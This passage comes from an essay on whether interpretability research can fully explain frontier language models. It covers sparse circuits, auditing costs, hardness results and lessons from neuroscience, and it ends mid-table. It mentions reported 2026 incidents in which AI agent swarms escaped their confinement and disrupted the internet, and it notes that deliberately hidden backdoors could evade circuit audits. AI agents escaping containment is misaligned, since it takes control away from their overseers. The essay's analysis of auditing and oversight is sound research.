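Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that VPD found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons, although it was free to find more. If the neurons held many overlapping features, one would expect more subcomponents than neurons. Linsefors, a co-author of the VPD paper, still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, and argues that having it everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons while researchers who study the residual stream still need to separate overlapping directions. But the count comes from a small model and a method that favours using few parts, so it is suggestive at best.

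### Training models with few connections

VPD and neuron descriptions explain a model that already exists. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried changing the model instead, training small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all their weights to be zero.

Training is standard, except that after each step the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually lowers the number it keeps, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. At that level, a matrix connecting 1,000 inputs to 4,000 neurons, which would normally have 4 million nonzero weights, has 4,000, or one per neuron on average. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so the limit strongly favors keeping each concept in one place.

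To find circuits, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it with everything else fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double ones. A later attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second neuron's output to copy its type to the end of the string. The mechanism had only a handful of parts, with few enough connections to draw on a page.

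Another circuit averaged a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to determine whether the model should close one list or two nested lists. The researchers predicted that this would fail on long inputs, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. When they gave the model longer lists, it made this mistake. Few of the circuits found in ordinary language models have allowed researchers to predict an error on unstudied inputs from an explanation of the mechanism.

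Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run, partly because AI chips are designed for matrices full of nonzero numbers. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, a sparse equivalent would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Larger sparse models offered a better combination of ability and interpretability, but the team had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

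Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 suggests that some of this penalty may be avoidable, since ordinary design improvements made its neurons readable without making the network larger. Those improvements did not limit the number of connections between neurons, however, and OpenAI's circuits are easy to follow because they have few connections.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with a set of "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. Researchers can then change an interpretable part of the sparse model and see whether the dense model's behaviour changes to match. The early results were encouraging, but a sparse copy, like a transcoder, may compute its outputs differently from the original. The 2026 release by Lin, Chanin and Hanna also featured weight-sparse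 transformers.

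## What a complete account of a frontier model would require

If one of these methods broke a frontier model into parts that a person could label, the feasibility of a full account would depend on how much there was to check and how anyone could tell that the account was right.

### The cost in hours

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million features and covers a single layer. Spending one minute on each feature would take about 570,000 hours, or some 280 working years. About two thirds of the features are dead, and skipping those would cut the job to roughly 100 working years, which a hundred people could finish in a year.

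In a minute, a person can read a few passages and judge whether a label fits them, but doesn't have time to look for text that should have activated the feature and did not, or to clamp the feature and watch the output. At an hour per feature, checking the 12 million working features would take one person 6,000 working years.

Studying interactions between features would take longer than studying the features individually. The full dictionary contains about 6 × 10¹⁴ pairs, and a minute on each would take nearly five billion working years.

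Sparsity makes most of this work unnecessary for any one piece of text. If 300 features are active on a token, they form about 45,000 pairs. Ten million such tokens could contain at most 4.5 × 10¹¹ pairs, which is under 1% of the pairs that the working features could form. For ten billion tokens, the same calculation gives a limit higher than the total number of possible pairs, so it no longer shows that any can be skipped. Many pairs would recur and many would never occur, but researchers have the least data on the rare ones.

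Researchers can also group features. Templeton and colleagues found that features with similar directions usually have related meanings. Near a feature for immunology, they found clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and laboratory techniques, with legal and social immunity farther away. If every thousand features could count as one group, the 12 million features would become 12,000 groups with 72 million pairs. Examining each pair for a minute would take about 600 working years.

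But a group of features that works for one purpose may fail for another. In the acronym example, researchers could merge three features for "digital" because only the letter D mattered. They might need to keep those features separate for a prompt about digital watches. Some regions of the dictionary, including the one around the feature for internal conflict, also lack clear boundaries.

### The cost in computation

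These estimates take the dictionary of features as given, although it is incomplete. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of how many there were and no way to know when they had found them all.

Finding rare features takes a lot of computation. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Each training step also takes more computation when the dictionary is larger, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of features. Going from 12 million working features to a billion, an 83-fold increase, would take about 7,000 times as much computation.

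Templeton and colleagues expected that extracting every feature from every layer would need much more computation than training the model had. They called this untenable and suggested reducing the computation by building SAEs from many experts, so that only part of the dictionary runs on each token, and by finding ways to learn rare features from fewer examples.

This is a strong argument against using the SAEs of 2024 to reverse-engineer a model completely. It is weaker against methods that start from neurons, because a model has a fixed number of neurons and researchers don't have to train a second network to find them. They would still have to do the work of explaining how the neurons interact.

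### Features spread across layers

Some obstacles would remain no matter how many people or computers worked on the problem. One is that a feature can be spread across several layers, because training rewards a model for its output and rarely favors keeping a feature in one layer. For example, layer 17 might contribute 60% of a feature's strength and layer 18 the other 40%. Templeton and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition and think it is common in large models.

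If a feature is spread across several layers, someone who studied only the MLP in layer 17 would see a fragment of it, which might look like noise. Labelling more fragments would not help. An SAE on the residual stream does better because the stream sums the outputs of all earlier layers, but it still misses what later layers add.

Cross-layer transcoders let one feature write to several layers, but each feature still reads from only one. A concept that the model detects gradually over several layers could therefore be split among several features. Templeton and colleagues expected many features to be spread over several attention heads in a similar way.

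### Self-repair

Ablating a component is supposed to show what it contributes, but the result can be wrong if other components compensate, which researchers call self-repair.

Suppose a main attention head adds 4 to the score of the right answer and a backup head adds 1. When researchers remove the main head, the backup increases its contribution to 4. The total falls only from 5 to 4, so the main head seems to contribute only 1. Removing the backup alone also lowers the total by 1. Removing both lowers it by 5, so the two separate tests account for only 2 of the 5 points.

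Some self-repair needs no backup, because transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before using it. If the stream consists of two contributions at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4, its length is 5, and rescaling it to 1 leaves them at 0.6 and 0.8. If researchers remove the first contribution, the second rises from 0.8 to 1, which makes everything it supports 25% stronger even though no component has changed its behaviour.

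Researchers can read each head's contribution to the score from an undisturbed run, which would give the correct values of 4 and 1 in the first example, but they can't learn from that run what the model would do without the head. For that, they have to remove components in combination, and the number of combinations rises quickly. A set of 300 components has about 45,000 pairs, 4.5 million groups of three and nearly 20 billion groups of five.

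### Long runs

Most circuit studies explain how a model produces a single token. A frontier model working as an agent may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens while it writes files, uses tools and reads the results. Its weights stay the same throughout, so there are no new components to map. But a note the model wrote hours earlier, or a message from another agent, may cause an action, and a map of the network's components would not include either.

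Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, mentions reports from the summer of 2026 that swarms of AI agents had escaped the environments meant to confine them and disrupted parts of the public internet, often without the knowledge of the leading AI companies that had built them. Explaining such an incident would require tracing influences through several copies of a model and everything they wrote to each other.

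Small errors also add up. An explanation that predicted each token correctly 99.99% of the time would have a 37% chance of getting 10,000 tokens in a row right, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting 100,000 right. Most of the errors might be harmless, such as predicting "big" instead of "large". Predicting something coarser, such as whether the agent will delete a file, would make more sense, but researchers would then need to know which small differences can grow into large ones.

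### How hard circuits are to find

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyzes mathematically how hard it is to search for circuits in MLPs. A typical task is to find the smallest set of neurons that still gives the same output on one input when the rest of the network is removed. Testing one candidate set takes only a single run, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ possible subsets.

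Many such tasks are NP-hard. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think none can. Finding a small circuit that works on every possible input is harder still, because even testing one candidate may mean trying all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many of the tasks remain hard even if the network has few layers, or if an approximate answer will do.

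Researchers can feasibly find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, though it may not be the smallest such circuit. They put the neurons in any order and remove them from the front of the list until the output changes. The last set that worked is the circuit, and the next neuron on the list is one it needs. By repeatedly halving the range in which the change occurs, they can find that neuron among a million in about 20 runs. But the circuit may include thousands of neurons that do nothing.

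Hardness results concern the worst case, so they don't show that researchers will fail to find the circuits in a particular language model. Mathematicians prove these results by constructing networks in which finding the circuit would amount to solving a difficult puzzle, and ordinary training may never produce networks like these. Similarly, finding the shortest delivery route is NP-hard, but delivery companies plan good routes every day. A full account of a model also may not need the smallest circuits.

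Finding the smallest circuit in a network is NP-hard, so if NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists believe, no tool can do it quickly for every network. An auditor who finds no circuit for some dangerous behaviour therefore can't assume that the search would have found one if it existed. This matters most if someone has deliberately hidden a mechanism, because the network may then be much closer to the worst case for the search.

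### Several explanations for one network

Even an exhaustive search may not settle how a network works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either case.

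The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. The researchers then worked out which logical operation each neuron in a circuit could represent. They found about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 altogether.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched their steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing their values had the same effect on the output as changing the values of the corresponding steps. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to map them onto the network.

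Larger networks allowed more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though adding tasks beyond the fourth made no clear difference. A frontier model is far larger and performs far more tasks, so these experiments can't show whether it would have more competing explanations or fewer.

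Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a somewhat larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), researchers studying language models can also get different circuits for the same behaviour depending on how they do the analysis.

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that using one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

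Having several explanations may be harmless if they all make the same predictions. Physicists can calculate a planet's orbit using either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and get the same result. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular problems directly and judging its work by its usefulness.

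The 85 circuits can make different predictions because each one only had to give the right answers with the rest of the network removed. If one circuit includes a neuron and another leaves it out, their predictions differ on whether editing that neuron in the full network should matter, and researchers can test that. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify every part it leaves out. The 45,000 interpretations show that the usual tests are easy to pass, not that every interpretation is equally good.

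### Proofs as a measure of understanding

A mathematical proof is the strictest test available. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses what was learned about some small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025), an interview with Gross, presents such proofs as a way to check whether interpretability is working.

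Each model received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest. Its single attention head gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copied what it attended to. Across 151 trained models, average accuracy was 99.92%.

Anyone can prove this figure without understanding the model by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. Someone who knows the mechanism can take shortcuts. Since the order of the numbers hardly matters, for example, one proof considers only sequences with at most three different numbers and allows for the worst that the remaining cases could do. These are three of the 102 strategies that Gross and colleagues tried:

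| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy guaranteed | Unexplained dimensions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Use the main parts of the mechanism | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column measures how much of the model's behaviour the proof still treats as arbitrary. Shorter proofs needed more understanding, so a vague explanation of attention would not shorten the proof. For a proof of a given length, a more accurate understanding gave a better guarantee.

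The guarantees got weaker because the explanation was not exact. Small, patternless errors remained in the weights, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose a network has 10,000 such errors, each of which can shift a score by 0.01 in either direction. If they are independent, they will typically shift it by about 1 in total. Without more information about the errors, a proof has to allow for a total shift of 100. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost always choose it, but the proof can't guarantee that it will.

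This happened in a model with one attention head, and a frontier model has far more places for errors to build up. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks. It proposes explanations that assume no pattern until someone points one out. Mathematicians reason like this when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it.

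For the same model that finds the largest number, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, a pattern nobody has noticed, such as a hidden backdoor, can overturn the conclusion. ARC expects that catching one will require building the explanation while the model is training, so that it can account for how training shaped the network.

### Counting surprise in bits

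ARC also proposes a method for scoring explanations, called surprise accounting. The score is the information needed to state an explanation plus the surprise that remains once someone has accepted it. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads.

ARC's example is a circuit of 15 logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, that is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads.

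| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs true three quarters of the time, so knowing that the last gate is an OR makes the result much less surprising. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half. One of the two must be true, so the final OR gate always outputs true.

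This also helps to decide whether a list of memorised answers counts as an explanation. If a shorter rule accounts for the same answers, the list has a higher total, so the rule is the better explanation. If no such rule exists, the list is as good an explanation as any.

### Letting AI do the work

The main reply to figures such as 280 working years is that AI can do the labelling. In 2023, OpenAI showed that GPT-4 could handle the volume by having it describe every neuron in GPT-2, but most of the descriptions were poor.

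Newer agents can run experiments before they write anything, and the 2026 results for neurons in a Qwen model were much better. Cammarata wants agents to test explanations of whole networks in the same way, running far more experiments than people could.

A million agents, each doing one check a minute around the clock, would get through the 12 million working features in one layer in 12 minutes. Checking every pair of those features would take them about 140 years. Automation therefore makes labelling fast, but the agents would have to be good at choosing which interactions to study.

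People would also have to know whether to trust the results. If 95% of the labels for 12 million features were correct, 600,000 would be wrong. A person could estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points by checking 1,000 randomly chosen labels, which would take about 17 hours at a minute each. That would be enough to judge the dictionary as a whole, but if a dangerous behaviour depended on ten particular features, the chance that the sample included any of them would be under 0.1%.

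Using another language model as the judge is faster, but both models may accept the same wrong explanation. The high scores for features from random networks show how easily a description can pass. Cheating is harder if an agent must state in advance how much an edit will change the model's output, and a separate program then makes the edit and records the result. Agents could still choose easy edits, so someone else should choose the edits.

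Proofs are even better suited to automation, because a computer can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Surprise accounting has a similar advantage. ARC hopes to have an algorithm adjust an explanation's parameters to minimize its total surprise, much as training adjusts a model's weights. The result might be a mathematical object too large for anyone to read. It could still help verify that a model will not do something, but it would not give people the kind of understanding they get from a circuit diagram.

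### What "less than 0.01%" could mean

Hilton estimated, in response to Cammarata's essay, that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Newsroom America reports the number without a unit, and its meaning depends greatly on which unit is used.

If we measure understanding by counting parameters, Hilton's figure of 0.01% comes to 100 million in a trillion-parameter model, which is more than the entire language model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into subcomponents. That figure looks too high if understanding a parameter means knowing what it does in every context. If we instead count neurons with one recognisable job, Cammarata's audits suggest a figure of about 90%. The two figures are compatible because someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they produce an answer.

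Researchers can also test an explanation by substituting it for part of the model and measuring how well the model still works. When OpenAI did this with its GPT-4 dictionary, the result was nearly perfect on the usual score but looked much worse when compared with models trained using less computation. Neither test measures how much of the dictionary a person understands.

Bits are the most principled unit, but they don't give a simple percentage either. In ARC's circuit, the best explanation lowers the total by 233 bits. Pointing out the final OR gate lowers it by 149 bits, or 64% of that reduction, but describes only one gate in 15. Adding the pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, although the full explanation depends on it, so a researcher halfway to the answer could appear to have made no progress. For a frontier model, nobody knows the total for the best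 explanation, which is needed to calculate a percentage.

Hilton's number makes more sense as a judgement about how far the field has to go than as a measurement. His own test, estimating a model's average error from its weights, can be difficult even for networks with a few hundred parameters. Researchers could report progress more usefully by stating the model, the behaviour, the range of inputs and the error in their predictions.

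## What neuroscience's difficulties suggest

Neuroscientists studied networks of neurons long before language models existed, and they still can't fully explain how even a very small brain produces behaviour. Interpretability researchers may do no better. They may have an advantage in that they can read every number in a language model, whereas neuroscientists have mostly lacked data. However, a study of a computer chip suggests that having all the data is not enough.

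### A microprocessor treated as a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. Another team had already photographed its circuits under a microscope and mapped all 3,510 transistors. A simulator built from that map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, so Jonas and Kording could measure anything and repeat any experiment exactly. They studied three behaviours of the chip: starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

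Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. Separate modules do each of these jobs, and the modules consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. None of the standard methods led to this description:

| Analysis | Finding | Why it misled |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
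| Remove one transistor at a time | Some seemed necessary for only one game | They do simple jobs that have nothing to do with a particular game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few responded strongly to brightness | The examples shown had no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are a by-product of the computation |
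| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Some real connections between modules | It also missed a real connection and found a false one |
| Reduce all activity to six signals | Matches with the chip's clock and its read-write signal | This reveals little about how the chip processes information |

The removal experiment is the closest to ablating features in a language model. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected only one or two games, and a careless researcher might conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong. If only one of the three games subtracted two numbers while starting up, a transistor needed for subtraction would look specific to that game. Researchers who ablate a feature on three prompts can make the same mistake.

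The study is better evidence against these methods than against reverse-engineering in general. A game uses many parts of the chip at once, and Jonas and Kording think the removals might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can make a model do this, as Anthropic did when it tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 10,000 sums. The study also didn't include any method that follows one computation from step to step, as attribution graphs do.

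Lazebnik had already made a similar argument about cell biology in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He imagined biologists trying to repair a broken radio by removing parts from working ones. One laboratory finds that the music stops without the aerial and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds radios that play without the aerial but need a different part, and the two argue until somebody discovers a switch that selects which part the radio uses. Even a full catalogue of parts and connections wouldn't help if the fault was that several parts were out of tune.

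Lazebnik blamed vague diagrams and thought biologists needed a precise, quantitative language like the one engineers use for circuits. Interpretability researchers already have equations for every layer of a transformer, but they don't know how to look at a group of components and recognise its function, as an engineer can recognise an amplifier.

### The worm's wiring diagram

Researchers published a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, but forty years later nobody can use the diagram to fully explain its behaviour.

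In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared the wiring diagram with how the neurons respond to one another. They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded the responses of the others. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 6% of the tested pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many pairs with a direct connection in the diagram showed no effect.

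The researchers then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram. The simulation predicted the strengths of the responses less accurately than guessing the average response for every pair would have. When they adjusted the strength and sign of each connection to best fit the measurements, the predictions improved but were still poor.

One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without passing through a synapse. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites it because it also releases signalling molecules called neuropeptides. In mutant worms that lack much of this signalling, predictions from the wiring diagram were somewhat better.

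Language models don't have this problem, because their weights give the exact strength and sign of every connection and no signal travels by any other route. Running the weights runs the model itself rather than a simulation of it. The worm shows how much an incomplete diagram can leave out, so it gives little reason for pessimism about language models. The microprocessor is a more worrying comparison because its diagram was complete.

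### What the fly's wiring made predictable

The fruit fly has a far larger brain than the worm, but its wiring diagram has already been more useful. The version that *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* describes has 139,255 neurons and about 2.7 million connections between them. (A connectome is a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system.)

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used an earlier version to build a very simple simulation. Every neuron follows the same rule, adding up its inputs, gradually losing the total, and firing if the total reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses multiplied by a constant, the only number the researchers had to adjust. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis,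 its feeding tube, also became active. This happened every time with the real wiring, but only once in 100 simulations when they shuffled the connection strengths.

The researchers then tested the simulation's predictions on living flies. Of 106 types of neuron in the feeding region, the simulation predicted that 11 would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. Another 4 also did, contrary to its predictions. That makes 95% of the predictions correct, but predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%. It is more impressive that the simulation identified 10 of the 14 types that caused extension, with only one false alarm.

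The simulation predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits feeding. Researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food, but an experiment confirmed the prediction. The simulation did badly with neurons that inhibit others or release neuropeptides, as one would expect from the results in worms.

Researchers can make more detailed predictions when they know the brain's task as well as its wiring. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting pathways and trained its 734 unknown values on videos, without using neural recordings from flies. Together, their ten best networks correctly predicted whether each of 32 types of neuron prefers light or dark. When the researchers chose the unknown values at random, the wiring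 still predicted this preference but not which direction of motion a neuron responds to. A network trained with only a coarse version of the wiring also made poor predictions.

Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, went further and isolated a mechanism. They activated neurons in a simulation of the fly's nerve cord, found the one that best produced a walking rhythm, and removed other neurons until only a minimal circuit of three neurons remained. OpenAI's researchers found circuits in their weight-sparse transformers in much the same way.

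These results may not carry over to language models, because a fly is born with much of its wiring, while a language model learns all its weights. Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that fly brains closely resemble one another, and that their function depends more on wiring and less on learning than the mammalian cortex's does.

A simulation can also behave realistically when its mechanism is wrong. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated body walked very much like a real fly because the trained network compensated for the wrong brain. A transcoder that reproduces a model's output could similarly be wrong about the model's mechanism.

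### Concept cells and sparse coding

Neuroscientists have found neurons that resemble the Golden Gate Bridge feature. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from people with epilepsy, whose doctors had put electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. One neuron responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to photographs and drawings of Halle Berry, and even to her written name. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

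The comparison makes it more plausible that a network can represent a person or landmark regardless of how it appears. It also shows how easily a label can be too narrow. The researchers could show each patient only about a hundred pictures in a session, and the Jennifer Aniston neuron later turned out to respond also to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Goodfire, by contrast, could check its descriptions of neurons against billions of tokens. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that studies of single neurons in artificial networks relied too heavily on intuition, and urged researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that experiments could refute.

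Sparse autoencoders also have their origin in neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field were trying to explain why many neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular angle and place. They took small patches of nature photographs and looked for a set of patterns φ that could rebuild each patch with only a few of them active:

patch ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

As in an SAE, the training objective combined squared error with a penalty on the strengths a₁, a₂ and so on. The main difference is that Olshausen and Field searched for the best strengths for each patch, while an SAE's encoder computes the strengths in one step. The patterns they found looked like short edges at various angles, much like those the neurons respond to.

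Olshausen and Field could compare their patterns with decades of brain recordings, but nobody has an independent list of the features in Claude. Olshausen and Field had found their patterns using only photographs, with no brain data, so a sparse dictionary can find sensible patterns just because its data contain them. This is probably also why SAEs find features in random networks.

### Stimulation and lesions

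Steering a model is like stimulating a brain. Shiu and colleagues activated neurons with light to see whether a fly would extend its proboscis, just as Anthropic's researchers clamped features to see what Claude would write. Neither experiment establishes whether those neurons or features normally cause the behaviour.

Neuroscientists also have to ask whether a stimulus is stronger than anything that occurs naturally. Randi and colleagues chose pulses of light that produced responses about as large as those a worm has to smells. By that standard, clamping a feature at ten times its maximum activation is a crude experiment. It is much easier to repeat, though, because a model gives the same activations every time for the same text and intervention, while the worms' responses varied between trials and sometimes changed from excitation to inhibition.

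Ablating part of a language model is like lesioning, or damaging, part of a brain. Neuroscientists have long known that a patient may recover from a lesion because other regions take over, which resembles self-repair in language models. The effect of a lesion can also depend on the input. In the fly simulation, silencing one neuron usually mattered most when the taste of sugar was weak, because when it was strong, other neurons could still activate the motor neuron. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who ablates a feature only on easy prompts, where many other features also promote the right answer, could wrongly conclude that the feature does nothing.

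### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 cubes and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in each, about ten will seem active when none are.

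*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with its weights replaced by random numbers. Some activations appeared to correlate with whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and a probe could tell the two apart better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations, as it did for the dead salmon in the fMRI study. It doesn't help when a result is far better than chance but no better than a random network would give. To catch those cases, researchers need to run the same analysis on a copy of the model with random weights. They can also randomise a single block of layers or use a checkpoint from partway through training, depending on what they want to rule out. For probes, comparing with a random network removed some false discoveries and made many other results look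 less impressive. Interpretability has a better remedy here than neuroscience, because neuroscientists can't make a copy of a patient's brain with random connections.

Several explanations may still pass every test, as they did in the small XOR networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. If the data are compatible with many explanations, researchers can restrict what counts as an acceptable one, for instance by requiring it to be simple. If the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, researchers need more targeted interventions to tell which ones it uses.

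### Advantages over neuroscience

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah listed the reasons his work is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, and the neurons stay the same from one day to the next. He knows the weights of the connections as well as the wiring. He can switch off any neuron, set it to any value or edit a single connection. He can also generate an image that excites a neuron as much as possible, which helps separate what the neuron detects from what merely tends to appear with it.

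Some networks also have far fewer distinct parts to study than the brain. The first area of the human visual cortex has about 150 million neurons, but Olah counted only about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, because the network reuses each neuron at every position in an image. Transformers also reuse the same weights for every token, though a frontier model still has far too many neurons for a person to study each one.

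Perhaps the most important advantage over neuroscience is that everyone can study the same network. When a neuroscientist reports an interesting neuron, nobody else can record from it, and its discoverer soon loses access too. Researchers can copy a model for free, so one can start from a neuron that another has explained, but only if the developer releases the weights.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that researchers can record and repeat a model's training. Cammarata, for example, retrained InceptionV1.

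Jonas and Kording had most of these advantages too. They could read every transistor in their chip, remove any of them exactly and start again with a perfect copy, yet standard neuroscience methods still failed. The advantages make good experiments easy to run, but researchers still have to know which ones to run. Jonas and Kording at least knew that a short description of the chip existed, because engineers had designed it from one.

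### Is there a short description to find?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, start from the idea that people understand a system when they can describe it compactly, and they doubt that a trained network has such a description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go as well as the best programs do, although people have been writing books about the game for a very long time. Any small set of rules leaves out many others that would improve a player's game.

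A network that can handle images or language should be harder still to summarise, because it has to know so much about the world. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. An adult knows that they are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. These facts can't be derived from any general principle, so a system that knows them has to store them, along with facts about thousands of other things.

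Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom, and some neuroscientists hope for a similar summary of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording reply that this works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each neuron may be different, and its connections can reflect everything the animal has experienced.

People can briefly describe how the network came about by giving its architecture, objective, learning rule and the source of its training data. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend that neuroscientists study how the brain learns instead of trying to describe everything it has learned.

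This is a strong argument against a short account of everything a model knows, but a weaker one against an account of how it uses that knowledge. No rule will generate a list of the world's capitals, but "find the country, then look up its capital" is a short and useful description of how to use such a list. The Dallas experiment found a procedure like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Accounting for all of a model's procedures is still difficult because a network doesn't store them separately from its facts, and there may be a great many of them.

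A network can also be hard to understand when its description is short. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could compress some image classifiers to about 100,000 numbers, which would fit in a book, but nobody could understand the network by reading the book.

A description of the training process cannot replace an explanation of the trained model. Someone who knew the architecture, objective and data of the small transformer that learned modular addition would not have known that it used Fourier transforms. Lappalainen and colleagues needed both the task and the detailed wiring to predict the activity of the fly's neurons. The training process might also be the wrong thing to study for safety, because two models trained in nearly the same way could differ in whether they contain a backdoor.

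Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that they may be wrong. They write that people may eventually find a language for describing trained networks, and that future AI systems might understand networks that humans never could.

### Marr's levels

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as understanding. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr set out three levels at which someone can explain a system that processes information. Here they are for addition, first on the chip and then in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

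| Level | Question | Microprocessor | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
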